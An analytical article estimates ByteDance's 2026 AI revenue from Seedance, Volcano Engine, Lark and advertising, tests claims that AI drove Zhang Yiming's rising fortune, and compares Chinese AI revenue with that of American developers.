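ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in February 2026 and Seedance 2.5 on July 31. The new version makes clips of up to 30 seconds, twice the previous limit, and can extend them to several minutes. It accepts up to 30 images, ten video clips and ten audio clips as references, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). Users can also change a chosen moment in a video without regenerating the whole video.

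Consumers use Seedance through other ByteDance products, including the video-making site Jimeng (called Dreamina abroad), the editing app Jianying (the Chinese version of CapCut) and Doubao. ByteDance sells consumers memberships and credits, according to 钛媒体's *别再管豆包收费了，Seedance正在疯狂吸金*. Companies pay by the token. In March, ByteDance set the price of Seedance 2.0 at 46 yuan per million tokens, or about 1 yuan per second of video, according to a DoNews list of headlines about Volcano Engine.

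That price explains why some of the first big customers were makers of short dramas, which Chinese viewers watch on their phones in episodes of a minute or two. For a series of 80 episodes of 90 seconds each, or 7,200 seconds in total, generating three versions of every shot and keeping one would cost about 22,000 yuan. 王 reported in *单月营收超10亿元，Seedance 2.0撑起火山引擎MaaS狂奔* that making a series the traditional way often costs several hundred thousand yuan or more. But producers still film many scenes, and use Seedance mainly for scenery, transitions and shots where nobody's lips need to match the words.

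People also seem to use Seedance mainly for work. Tan Dai, the president of Volcano Engine, told 36Kr in *专访火山引擎谭待* (2026) that people had used earlier video models more at weekends, but that weekday use of Seedance 2.0 was more than twice weekend use. He expects drama to become a small part of the business. Some robotics companies already use Seedance to make training footage that would be difficult to film, and carmakers could do the same for rare road conditions.

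### How much Seedance earns

In early June, Chinese media reported that Seedance was bringing in more than 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) a month. Another version of the leak put annualized revenue at $2 billion. Tan said all the circulating figures were wrong and too high, but he didn't give a correct one, according to 第一财经's *火山引擎谭待：Seedance2.0收入没有传言那么高* (2026).

Other statements from inside the company suggest that the leaked figure was premature but not wildly wrong. Tan told 36Kr in June that Volcano Engine was selling somewhat more of Seedance than of its language models. If business customers provided nine tenths of the $4 billion in annualized revenue in July, and Seedance provided half of their share, it was earning $1.8 billion a year, or about 1 billion yuan a month. Demand was growing quickly, so Seedance might have been earning much less in May. But this estimate relies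 on 虎嗅网's guess about business customers' share, and the balance between video and text may have changed after June.

By November, half of Seedance's revenue came from abroad, and its overseas revenue had grown nearly fivefold in six months. A person close to Volcano Engine gave these figures to 智能涌现, according to 凤凰网科技's *Seedance海外收入占比达50%，过去半年增长近5倍* (2026). If domestic revenue had stayed the same, total revenue would have risen by about two thirds. In China, the biggest buyers are other internet companies. Tencent, a rival of ByteDance in games and social media, is among the top three, and the video site Bilibili is in the top ten.

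The domestic market may have weakened, however. 钛媒体's *AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价*, published in September, reports that the market for AI short dramas had peaked and Seedance's prices had begun to fall. In the first half of the year, buyers had almost no bargaining power. A falling domestic share could therefore mean growth abroad, weaker sales at home, or both.

No figures are available for what Seedance costs to run, so its revenue does not show whether it makes a profit. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, told Global Times that Seedance had turned generative AI into a business with "real cash flow", which is a fair description of its sales. But a manager at Coze, ByteDance's platform for building AI agents, said that selling access to the basic models alone made no money and could lose it. Coze sells video tools to get customers to use more tokens,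 and video already accounts for most of its token use.

### The copyright dispute

Seedance 2.0 could generate characters that belong to Hollywood studios. In February 2026 the Motion Picture Association, the trade body of the big American studios, sent ByteDance a letter demanding that it stop infringing the studios' copyright.

According to Tan, the version of Seedance that companies can build into their own software came out in April, at least two months late, mainly because ByteDance was working on copyright protection. ByteDance probably lost some sales during the delay, when interest in Seedance was highest. The company added further safeguards in August, according to TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026).

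On August 17, ByteDance and the MPA signed a global memorandum of understanding. Press accounts don't give its terms, so it is unclear whether ByteDance will pay the studios or only block their characters. The same month, Disney agreed with TikTok to let creators use characters and clips from hundreds of its titles, including Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars*, in short videos. The videos will appear on TikTok and on a Disney+ channel, first in the United States and later worldwide, according to 杨 (2026), in *消息称字节Seedance海外收入占比已达50%*. Accounts of the agreement don't mention a license to train Seedance on Disney's films.

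Chinese reports attribute the growth in Seedance's overseas revenue to these agreements. The agreements may have reassured some customers, but they came about halfway through the six months in which the revenue grew. Revenue also grew because ByteDance opened the overseas version to more companies, which it had not fully done by early June.

### Volcano Engine

Volcano Engine rents out computing power and, increasingly, access to ByteDance's models, including Seedance. A bank, for instance, can run an AI help desk without owning a model by sending each customer's question to Volcano Engine, which runs the model on its own chips and returns the answer. The industry calls this "model as a service", or MaaS.

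Volcano Engine charges by the token. Its main language model, Doubao 2.1 Pro, costs 6 yuan per million input tokens and 30 yuan per million output tokens. A bank that sends 2,000 tokens and gets 500 back pays 0.027 yuan, so a million such exchanges would cost 27,000 yuan (about $4,000). Input that the system has recently processed and stored costs 1.2 yuan per million tokens, and a faster model, 2.1 Turbo, costs half as much as Pro. ByteDance estimates that using Pro costs nearly 80% less than using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

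In 2024, Volcano Engine was one of the first Chinese companies to cut its prices to almost nothing. Tan says it did so because models could only chat then, and chat was worth no more than that. He no longer advertises very low prices, because he thinks companies will pay more for a model that can write software or finish a long task. Video is even more lucrative. At the March price, one second of Seedance video cost as much as about 33,000 output tokens from Doubao 2.1 Pro, enough text for a short book chapter or two.

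### Tokens and market share

ByteDance prefers to measure its AI business by the number of tokens its models process. According to the company, the daily total rose from 120 billion in May 2024 to 120 trillion in March 2026 and 180 trillion in June. More than 200 companies had each used over 1 trillion tokens, twice as many as at the end of 2025.

But the 180 trillion figure includes all the tokens used by ByteDance's own products, such as Doubao. Dividing the annualized revenue of $4 billion (27.2 billion yuan) by a year of tokens at June's rate gives only about 0.4 yuan per million tokens, a third of Doubao 2.1 Pro's price even for stored input. Large customers get discounts and older models cost less, but the most likely explanation is that nobody outside ByteDance pays for most of the tokens.

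The research firm IDC puts Volcano Engine's share of China's public-cloud market for model access at 49.5%, measured by tokens rather than revenue. Customers used 1,944 trillion tokens on Chinese public clouds in 2025, according to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). Volcano Engine's share comes to about 2.6 trillion tokens a day.

ByteDance's total in June 2025 was somewhat under 18 trillion tokens a day, judging by its more than tenfold growth over the following year. If June was typical of 2025, outside customers used roughly one in seven of those tokens. Their share may have risen since, because business use grew quickly in 2026, but ByteDance hasn't published the figure.

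### The 15 billion yuan target

ByteDance's 2026 AI revenue target of 15 billion yuan (about $2.2 billion), reported in June, covers only Volcano Engine's sales of access to models, not Doubao subscriptions, Lark or advertising. At the end of 2025, Volcano Engine expected 10 billion yuan for 2026, and it raised the figure in April, according to 王. Its revenue from model access in 2025 was about 1.5 billion yuan, so the new target would require tenfold growth in a year.

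These numbers are leaks, but Tan confirmed in June that Volcano Engine had raised its target for the year, without giving the amount.

Based on the July figure, 15 billion yuan seemed achievable. If model access provided 90% of the $4 billion, it brought in about 2 billion yuan that month. At that rate, it would bring in about 12 billion yuan from July to December, so Volcano Engine would have needed just under 3 billion yuan from the first half of the year, or less than half a billion a month. Seedance's price cuts in September make the second half less certain, though lower prices can also bring in more customers.

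### Lark, Doubao Work and devices

ByteDance also sells companies Lark (called Feishu in China), a workplace app for messages, documents and meetings. It has been adding AI features that summarize, search and write. Lark's annualized revenue passed 3 billion yuan (about $0.4 billion) in 2025 and had more than doubled year on year by the second quarter of 2026, but Lark was still losing money, according to 丁 (2026), in *年化收入超30亿的飞书，成了豆包和火山的“小弟*. More than nine in ten of its new customers that quarter also bought its AI products.

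Not all of this is AI revenue, since many customers would pay for messaging and document tools even without AI. The distinction is getting harder to draw because, in the July reorganization, ByteDance merged Lark's product team into Doubao's and its sales team into Volcano Engine's, as Caixin reported in *Tech Brief (July 31)* (2026). Companies may soon buy Lark, Doubao and model access from the same salesperson.

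ByteDance launched Doubao Work, its first large product after the merger, on August 25. It breaks an office task into steps, uses other software to carry them out and, with permission, can operate the user's computer (Lv, *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China's Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI*, 2026). In November, ByteDance announced that Doubao Work had passed 8 million daily users (DoNews, *豆包工作上线三个月，DAU 已突破 800万*, 2026). That is about 4% of the main app's daily audience. Office workers are more likely than casual users to have an employer who will pay, but ByteDance did not disclose the product's revenue.

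ByteDance also puts its Doubao models in other companies' devices. It counts more than 700 million of these, including phones, computers and over 7 million cars. Nine of the world's ten largest phone makers are customers of Volcano Engine. The number of devices is a poor guide to what ByteDance earns from them, because a phone maker might pay for every request or only a small fixed fee.

### AI inside Douyin and TikTok

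ByteDance also earns money from AI inside Douyin and TikTok, whose software predicts which advertisements a person will respond to as well as which videos they will watch. Suppose an advertiser pays Douyin 2 yuan per click. If Douyin shows the advertisement 1,000 times and ten viewers click, it earns 20 yuan. If a better model chooses the viewers and eleven click, Douyin earns 22 yuan from the same number of showings. The 10% increase counts as advertising revenue.

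Generative AI adds a second route by making advertisements cheaper to produce. Kickart, a ByteDance tool built on Seedance, can take a single photograph of a product, identify what might appeal to buyers, write a script and produce a video. Given ten products and ten videos to imitate, it can make 100 advertisements at once. An advertiser can then test them all and spend more on those that sell. ByteDance earns a little from producing the videos and possibly much more from selling the advertising space.

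Cheaper short dramas could help in the same way. Hongguo, ByteDance's free short-drama app, had 368 million monthly users in June, almost as many as Doubao, according to 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026). When producers use Seedance to make more dramas, Hongguo has more to show and more space for advertisements.

Nobody outside ByteDance can measure these gains, but even a small percentage increase could matter. If better models raised ByteDance's annual revenue of $200 billion by 2%, they would add $4 billion, as much as its entire large-model business would bring in over a year at July's rate. The added revenue would probably also be more profitable, because showing a better-chosen advertisement costs little more than showing a bad one. But ByteDance was making such gains long before the AI boom of 2026.

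### AI revenue beside group revenue

The table compares the reported figures with ByteDance's 2025 revenue, using a rate of 6.8 yuan to the dollar. The reported figures overlap, so they can't be added. The $4 billion includes Seedance and most of what Volcano Engine earns from models.

| Business | Revenue | Share of $200 billion | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All large-model business | $4 billion, annualized from July 2026 | 2% | Internal company figure |
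| Volcano Engine model access, 2026 | $2.2 billion | 1.1% | Leaked target |
| Volcano Engine model access, 2025 | $0.2 billion | 0.1% | Leak |
| Seedance | Over $1.8 billion, annualized from spring 2026 | 0.9% | Leak, denied as too high |
| Lark | Over $0.4 billion, annualized in 2025 | 0.2% | Leak |
| Doubao app, before subscriptions | Under $0.06 billion, annualized | Under 0.03% | Leak |
| AI in Douyin and TikTok | Unknown | Unknown | None |

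ByteDance's large-model business is growing much faster than the rest of the company, but from a very low base. At July's rate, its revenue over a full year would be less than a tenth of the $45 billion that ByteDance added to its revenue in 2025. It would be 1.7% of the company's total revenue at the rate for the first half of 2026, which was $240 billion a year.

Doubao has the most users of ByteDance's AI products but earns almost the least. Its 419 million monthly users make it one of the most popular apps in China, yet in the first half of the year it brought in perhaps a thirtieth of what Seedance reportedly earned. Even if Seedance earned only half the leaked amount, it earned far more than Doubao. Doubao may still be worth its cost, because it collects questions and corrections that help ByteDance improve its models, keeps people from moving to a rival's assistant, and could later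 carry more shopping or advertising. These are reasons to expect future revenue, but the number of users doesn't show whether it will come.

How much AI adds to Zhang's fortune depends mainly on how much investors will pay for each dollar of AI revenue. In September, the funds valued ByteDance at an average of about 2.4 times its revenue over the previous twelve months. At that ratio, $4 billion of AI revenue is worth about $10 billion and adds less than $2 billion to Zhang's net worth after Bloomberg's discount. An investor who expected the AI business to keep growing rapidly might pay, for illustration, 20 times its revenue. That would value the business at $80 billion and add $15 billion to Zhang's net worth.

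## How analysts explained the rise

ByteDance doesn't report what it earns from AI, so commentators have had to judge how much AI added to Zhang's fortune. Some credit AI with nearly all the rise, while others point to the end of the American dispute over TikTok or the growth of ByteDance's older apps. They disagree less than their quotes suggest, because they were often talking about different gains, measured by different publishers in different months.

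### AI, TikTok or the older business

Rupert Hoogewerf, Hurun's chairman, gave AI the most credit for the rise. In October 2026 he said that Zhang's fortune had grown by 43% in a year, "almost all of it on the back of AI", according to an Associated Press article carried by Fortune. He noted that Doubao is China's most used AI assistant and said that 160 people on Hurun's list, about one in ten, now make their money from AI. If that count includes Zhang, it groups a man whose company earns most of its money from advertising with the founder of the AI start-up DeepSeek.

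Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, was more cautious, telling Bloomberg in September that Zhang had "stayed on course" and continued to "double down on AI investment". The remark was praise for Zhang's strategy and did not measure how much of his wealth came from it. Burleigh repeats it under a headline that credits AI with the whole $92 billion Zhang had gained since 2019. That is certainly too much, because he had made almost half of that gain by March 2025, when ByteDance was selling very little AI.

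Burleigh also mentions that ByteDance can train its models on data from its apps. That could be an advantage for a video model such as Seedance. The data has apparently helped the language models less, since Zhang complained in November that they were trained on too little data.

Ke Yan, an analyst at DZT Research in Singapore, emphasized TikTok, telling Bloomberg in June that "removing the US overhang unlocked the re-rating of the remaining ByteDance entity," in an article carried by Free Malaysia Today. In a re-rating, investors pay more for each dollar of a company's profit, usually because they consider the profit safer or expect it to grow faster.

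In the same article, Amy Lin of Capital Securities in Shanghai attributed the higher valuation to ByteDance's "strong fundamentals" and the success of apps such as Doubao. Lin did not expect the changes in the US to do major harm. This is compatible with Ke Yan's view, because handing over part of the American business could end a threat that had worried investors for years without hurting ByteDance much.

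When a magazine backed by the state-owned newspaper Securities Times ranked Zhang first in China, the newspaper also credited both the popularity of ByteDance's content platforms and the company's early bet on AI, according to The Standard's *Top mainland billionaires see fortunes surge on strength of AI*.

### How the explanations fit the timing

Ke Yan's explanation fits the June jump best, since more than half of that jump came from Bloomberg reducing its risk discount. It works less well for September, when Bloomberg didn't change the discount and the funds' new valuations probably dated from the end of June, five months after the TikTok transfer. It also doesn't easily explain why a buyer paid a price that valued ByteDance at $480 billion in November 2025, before the transfer, unless investors already expected a settlement.

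People were crediting AI for Zhang's growing fortune long before ByteDance earned much from it, which weakens that explanation. Hurun's 2025 global list showed his fortune up 76% to 435 billion yuan. The Standard's *DeepSeek founder three times richer than OpenAIs Altman* attributed the rise to ByteDance's growing valuation, "driven by its AI business". But Volcano Engine sold only about $0.2 billion of model access in all of 2025. Investors may have been expecting future AI revenue, or AI may have become the usual explanation for any rise in a technology fortune.

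Hurun estimated Zhang's wealth at about $66 billion in autumn 2025, $79 billion in mid-January 2026 and $100.5 billion on September 1. Nearly 40% of that increase came before ByteDance's main AI products of 2026. The company released Seedance 2.0 in February and started charging for Doubao in June.

Private share prices give the AI explanation more support. 董 reported that Caplight's estimate of ByteDance's valuation rose from around $330 billion in early 2026 to $630 billion in September. Revenue was growing by only about 30% a year, so something else must have made the shares more attractive. Seedance's success is a plausible explanation, but the TikTok settlement came during the same months. The $330 billion estimate was also probably out of date, since an auction a few weeks earlier had valued the company at $480 billion.

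The September gain on Bloomberg's index is easier to interpret because the discount stayed the same. The funds' average valuation rose by 14% between two sets of filings that were probably three months apart. A company whose revenue grows by 30% a year grows by about 7% in three months, so ordinary growth could explain roughly half of the rise. The rest could be due to AI, late reactions to the settlement, or a change in which investors Bloomberg counted.

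The reported results support Lin's "fundamentals" most clearly. ByteDance's revenue was about $28 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. TikTok's international advertising and e-commerce boosted revenue substantially, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026), and the overseas share of revenue passed 30%, 凤凰网科技 reports. Even at July's rate, the large-model business would have brought in only $2 billion in six months, equal to 7% of the increase. Its contribution was probably smaller, since AI sales were still growing quickly in the spring.

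### What "almost all" would require

Hoogewerf was describing Hurun's estimate, so his claim should first be tested against Hurun's numbers. If Hurun used a 20.3% stake and no discount in both years, it valued ByteDance at about $325 billion in 2025 and $495 billion in 2026. If "almost all" of that increase means 90%, his claim implies that AI added $153 billion, or 38 times what the large-model business was earning at an annual rate in July.

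If Hoogewerf is right, investors raised their valuation of ByteDance's older business by only $17 billion, or about 5%. This is the harder part of his explanation to believe, because advertising and e-commerce were producing most of a 30% increase in revenue and the threat of an American ban had just ended.

Hurun may also have switched from ByteDance's own share price in 2025 to investors' prices in 2026. Its implied valuation for 2025 is within 2% of ByteDance's buyback price that August, while its 2026 valuation is far above the $400 billion at which the company later offered to buy shares. At $400 billion, Zhang's gain on Hurun's list would have been about $15 billion instead of $34.5 billion, so the switch could account for more than half of the increase. Hurun hasn't explained its choice, though, and the match in 2025 could be a coincidence.

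AI cannot explain "almost all" of Zhang's gain on Bloomberg's index. He gained $48 billion between March 2025 and September 2026, and the smaller discount accounts for $11.5 billion to $17.6 billion of that. Even if AI caused all of the increase in ByteDance's valuation, it would explain only 63% to 76% of the gain.

In a more realistic estimate that also allows for growth in the older business, between $4 billion and $20 billion of the $48 billion (9% to 43%) came from investors paying more for each dollar of ByteDance's revenue or profit. That amount includes any effect of AI and the TikTok settlement.

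AI's contribution could fall outside this range, because AI also affects revenue and profit themselves. Hoogewerf's claim would be entirely correct under a very broad definition of "AI" that included the software that chooses videos on Douyin and TikTok, since nearly all of Zhang's money would then have come from AI. But that was already true in 2019, so it would do little to explain why he became Asia's richest person in 2026.

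### Paying for future AI profits

The best reply to these calculations is that investors value a company by its future profits rather than its current revenue, so a young business can be worth a great deal before it makes any profit. SoftBank counted Doubao's potential in its valuation at the end of 2024, when the app earned almost nothing.

Suppose such an investor wants a return of 12% a year. To value the AI business at an extra $153 billion now, the investor would have to expect it to be worth roughly $270 billion in five years. If investors then pay 20 times its annual profit, it would need to make about $13.5 billion a year by 2031, about a third of ByteDance's total profit in 2025.

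The business would have to pay for its chips and data centers before it earned that profit. ByteDance's spending plans for 2026 and 2027 imply depreciation of about $34 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years, and the company would have to keep replacing it. If all the equipment served the AI products, they would need annual revenue of at least $47.5 billion, not counting salaries and electricity. Revenue would have to grow twelvefold from July's rate, or about 64% a year over five years.

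This is ambitious but not absurd, since Volcano Engine was aiming for tenfold growth in model sales in 2026 alone. Some of the equipment will also improve advertising, so the AI products would need to bring in less revenue. But the starting figure may be too high. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* also puts ByteDance's AI revenue at $4 billion, but it doesn't name the source of the estimate, which includes cloud computing and related businesses.

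Competition makes such forecasts riskier. Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek released open models in 2026 that came close to the best American ones at coding and agent tasks and cost much less to use. ByteDance fell behind in that contest, according to 董, and it keeps most of its models closed. Investors who expect large AI profits must believe customers will keep paying ByteDance even though they can download a rival's model.

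Future profits could therefore justify a large contribution from AI to ByteDance's valuation, but they don't show that investors were paying for one. No fund has published how it divides its valuation of ByteDance between AI and the older apps. The price investors pay for each dollar of profit offers an indirect clue.

### Whether ByteDance is still cheap

Ke Yan added in June that ByteDance "still looks cheap on fundamentals", even after the re-rating. The table compares several valuations of ByteDance with the two main figures for its 2025 profit.

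| Valuation of ByteDance | Source of the valuation | Multiple of $42 billion profit | Multiple of $50 billion profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | Buyback, autumn 2026 | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| $491 billion | Investors' average, early June (estimate) | 11.7 | 9.8 |
| $558 billion | Fund marks, September (estimate) | 13.3 | 11.2 |
| $630 billion | Caplight, September | 15.0 | 12.6 |

Meta is the most natural comparison. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $117 billion, slightly less than ByteDance's, and grew at the same rate of about 30%. Yet in September the stock market valued Meta at about $1.7 trillion, three times the average valuation the funds gave ByteDance.

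Meta keeps more of its revenue as profit, which explains part of the difference. But to trade at only 13.3 times its profit, Meta would have to make $128 billion a year, or 55% of its revenue, which few companies manage. If Meta kept 35% (an illustrative figure), it would trade at about 21 times its profit. At that multiple, ByteDance would be worth around $880 billion.

ByteDance looks even cheaper if its AI spending is treated as temporary. At the previous year's profit margin, it would make $52 billion to $58 billion a year, and the funds' average valuation is only about ten times that. An investor who valued the older business at even 12 times that profit would have reached more than $600 billion without giving AI any value.

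ByteDance's low multiple is some evidence against the view that AI drove its valuation. Investors usually pay a high multiple of current profit when they expect a new business to earn large profits later. They paid a lower multiple for ByteDance than for Meta, which is also spending heavily on AI.

But political risk, limited disclosure and the difficulty of selling the shares also lower ByteDance's multiple. If the older business would be worth $630 billion without these problems and AI another $210 billion, a one-third discount would reduce the total to about $560 billion, close to the funds' average. AI would still make up a quarter of it. The comparison with Meta can't separate ByteDance's own discount from the lower prices that investors often pay for Chinese technology companies, including listed ones such as Tencent and Alibaba.

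The 23% rise in the multiple between March 2025 and September 2026 is more informative than its level, but it supports Ke Yan's explanation as much as Hoogewerf's. If investors had cut their discount for political risk from 25% to 10%, as Bloomberg did, that alone would have raised the multiple by 20%.

ByteDance's own buyback price gives even less reason to attribute the rise to AI. The Information reported that the buyback valuation rose 20%. That was less than the growth in revenue, so if the valuation is right, revenue growth could explain the increase without any AI premium.

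### A more skeptical case for a higher price

Xi Chunying, chairman of an association of smaller companies listed in Hong Kong, and the media entrepreneur Li Jing also value ByteDance more highly than the funds do, but they give AI a limited role in that valuation. Writing on Huxiu on October 19, they estimated that the company would be worth $700 billion to $900 billion if it listed as a whole, with full accounts and access to global investors. After Bloomberg's 10% discount, Zhang's stake would be worth $132 billion to $170 billion.

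One estimate multiplies a sustainable profit of $40 billion to $50 billion by 18 to 22, which gives $720 billion to $1.1 trillion. As a check, it also multiplies 2025 revenue by 2.5 to 4, which gives $500 billion to $800 billion. The results depend mostly on the choice of multiple, and the funds' average valuation falls in the lower half of the revenue-based range. The estimate also assumes that ByteDance solves the disclosure and liquidity problems that hold its price down, so it doesn't show that the funds have undervalued the shares as they are.

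Xi and Li attribute most of ByteDance's current value to the cash that Douyin and TikTok earn. They treat Doubao, Seedance and the rest of the AI business as an option, meaning it could become very valuable but might not. They think ByteDance could pass $1 trillion if AI becomes a second source of steady profit.

Xi and Li mainly criticize a table circulating in China that values 19 ByteDance businesses separately and lists a total of 13.8 trillion yuan. Its figures actually add up to 13.4 trillion yuan, or about $2 trillion. They object that the table counts the same assets repeatedly. It gives separate values to Doubao, the models behind it and the cloud business that sells them, although all three depend on the same technology. It also doesn't account for what the businesses would lose if they were split up. Doubao, for example, gets many of its users through ByteDance's other apps.

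Outside investors have since valued one of the 19 businesses, Anew Labs, which uses AI to develop drugs. The table lists Anew at 50 billion yuan, but investors valued it at $1.5 billion, or about 10 billion yuan, when it raised money in September.

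## The claim that China is better at earning money from AI

On September 16, 2026, the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times presented Zhang's rise as a sign of national strength. According to its headline, his position as Asia's richest person "reflects China's AI monetization edge", meaning an advantage in turning the use of AI products into revenue.

The reporter, Zhang Weilan, quotes two Chinese analysts. Tian Feng credited Seedance with real cash flow and said that making money in practice now matters more than the size of a model or the number of fundraising rounds. He thinks ByteDance used its years of experience recommending content to a huge audience to distribute AI products. Xiang Ligang, who heads the Information Consumption Alliance in Beijing, pointed to ByteDance's hundreds of millions of users and its skill at making money from technology.

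Neither analyst compares China with another country. Xiang says ByteDance has an edge over many other AI companies, but those could all be Chinese. The claim about China comes from the headline, and much more would have to be true for it to hold than for the analysts' remarks to hold. ByteDance would have to earn significant money from AI because of its audience, and Zhang's ranking would have to reflect those earnings. Other Chinese companies would also need to share ByteDance's advantage, and it would have to be an advantage over American companies.

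### ByteDance's AI revenue and its audience

ByteDance's annualized revenue from AI was $4 billion in July, almost as much as that of the Chinese AI developers Zhipu, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax combined a month or two later. But that was only about 2% of ByteDance's total revenue, and less than a seventh of its $29.6 billion loan in 2026.

ByteDance's audience explains Doubao's popularity better than this revenue. Doubao's users brought in very little before it introduced subscriptions. Most of the money comes from Volcano Engine's business customers, and a bank has little reason to choose a model because its own customers watch Douyin. Tencent is one of Seedance's biggest customers even though its own messaging app, WeChat, has 1.45 billion monthly accounts. Xiang's point about commercial skill is stronger, since ByteDance knows what advertisers and drama producers will pay for.

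Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi assistant, increased its AI revenue despite losing users at home. Kimi's monthly users fell by 55% to about 9 million by the end of 2025 as people moved to DeepSeek, according to Sacra's *Moonshot AI*. TechNode's *Kimi's Moonshot AI sees revenue surge* (2026) reports that K2.5, a model Moonshot released early in 2026, earned more in 20 days than the company had in all of 2025.

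Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3, in July. Its annualized revenue more than tripled, from $300 million in June to more than $1 billion in August, according to *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (杨, 2026), an article retelling a Bloomberg report. Revenue grew this much after Moonshot improved its model, even though the company had no large audience at home to sell to. Tian may still be right that a model's size matters less than what it earns, because a better model need not be a larger one.

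### What first place in Asia can show

Zhang's ranking is weak evidence about AI because his lead over Adani was small. AI revenue added more to his fortune than that lead, even if investors valued it no more highly than ByteDance's other revenue, so without AI, Adani might have stayed first. But a slightly larger risk discount or slightly slower growth at TikTok Shop would also have kept Adani ahead.

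The same reasoning gives odd results for other people who have held first place. Masayoshi Son's brief lead on Forbes's list in June would be evidence of an American advantage in AI, because SoftBank is a major shareholder in OpenAI. Ambani's first place on that list in November would be evidence that India was best at earning money from AI.

A person's place on a rich list also depends on how much of a company they own. If Zhang had sold most of his shares and kept 2% of ByteDance, that stake would have been worth about $10 billion in September after Bloomberg's discount, but the company would have earned the same amount from AI.

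### AI revenue at other Chinese companies

Alibaba is a better example than ByteDance of a Chinese company earning money from AI. Its revenue from AI-related products was 17.9 billion yuan (about $2.7 billion) in the quarter to September 2026, according to *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026). That is an annual rate of $10.7 billion, well over twice ByteDance's figure for July. These products brought in 6.6% of Alibaba's total revenue, and their revenue had at least doubled from a year earlier for the thirteenth quarter in a row.

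The companies may define AI revenue differently. Alibaba's "AI-related products" probably include computing power that other developers rent to run their own models, while ByteDance's figure covers its large-model business. Alibaba's figure also appears in its published results, whereas ByteDance's comes from an internal memo.

Most of Alibaba's AI revenue comes through its cloud business. According to Alibaba, AI products provided 30% of the cloud unit's revenue from outside customers in the March quarter. That outside revenue grew by 40% year on year in the March quarter, by 45% in the June quarter, according to results Alibaba (2026) published in August, and by 64% in the September quarter. The cloud business is also profitable, with a margin of 14.5% before interest, tax and amortization, though Alibaba doesn't give a separate margin for AI.

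Tencent has less AI revenue to show for its spending. Its main success is WorkBuddy, an AI agent for office work. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November that WorkBuddy's annualized revenue, based on the previous seven days, had passed $500 million (李, 2026, *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？*). That is more than twice what Tencent earns from its video-meeting software. Tencent's cloud revenue grew by 35%, but the company didn't disclose the amount.

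智东西 calculates in *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026) that Tencent's new AI products, including WorkBuddy, lowered its adjusted operating profit by about 15.2 billion yuan ($2.3 billion) in the third quarter. Without them, the profit would have been 83.3 billion yuan, so they reduced it by nearly a fifth. At the rate Lau gave, WorkBuddy would bring in only about 0.8 billion yuan a quarter.

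The smaller developers are growing fastest. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, had revenue of 954 million yuan in the first half of 2026, which The Information's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai’s API Sales Surge in First Half* gives as $142 million. 财新网's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) puts its annualized revenue in August at $1.6 billion, or about $133 million a month, nearly as much as it earned in the entire first half. MiniMax had revenue of $116.6 million in the first half and annualized revenue of $800 million in August, Sacra reports.

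DeepSeek's revenue is the least certain. According to Sacra, DeepSeek was seeking investment at a valuation of $75 billion, about 75 times its revenue, which implies revenue of around $1 billion a year.

The table puts these figures beside those of the two largest American AI developers. It uses a rate of 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

| Company | Annualized AI revenue | Date in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
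| Alibaba | $10.7 billion | July to September | Published quarterly revenue, times four |
| ByteDance | $4 billion | July | Internal company figure |
| Zhipu | $1.6 billion | August | Press report on its results |
| Moonshot | Over $1 billion | August | Leak of a figure given to investors |
| DeepSeek | About $1 billion (estimate) | October | Worked back from a proposed valuation |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | August | Research firm |
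| Tencent (WorkBuddy only) | Over $0.5 billion | November | Company statement |
| Anthropic | $81 billion | October 31 | Regulatory filing |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together | $100 billion | July | Writer's count |

### The comparison with American companies

American companies earn far more from AI than Chinese companies do. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. The seven Chinese figures add up to just under $20 billion, even though most of them are from later months, when revenue was higher. The Chinese total may also count some money twice, because AI developers such as Moonshot can be customers of Alibaba's cloud.

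Anthropic alone had annualized revenue of about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), which cites the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. 钛媒体's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reports that the figure had risen by $10 billion in a month. Anthropic therefore added almost as much annualized revenue in October as Alibaba had in total.

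The table leaves out Google because its AI revenue, like ByteDance's, is hard to measure. Google's Gemini models improve its search, advertising and cloud services, and much of the revenue they generate doesn't appear as AI revenue. Adding Google could only increase the American lead.

Over a full year, Anthropic's revenue grew faster than that of the listed Chinese developers, which suggests that they are not catching up. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier, as 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported in *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026*. In the first half, Zhipu's revenue grew fivefold and MiniMax's nearly fourfold. Moonshot's revenue grew faster than Anthropic's, at least for a few months. Its annualized revenue was $200 million in April, according to *Moonshot AI Eyes IPO as Kimi K3 Drives ARR to $300M* (Curry, 2026), and five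 times that in August.

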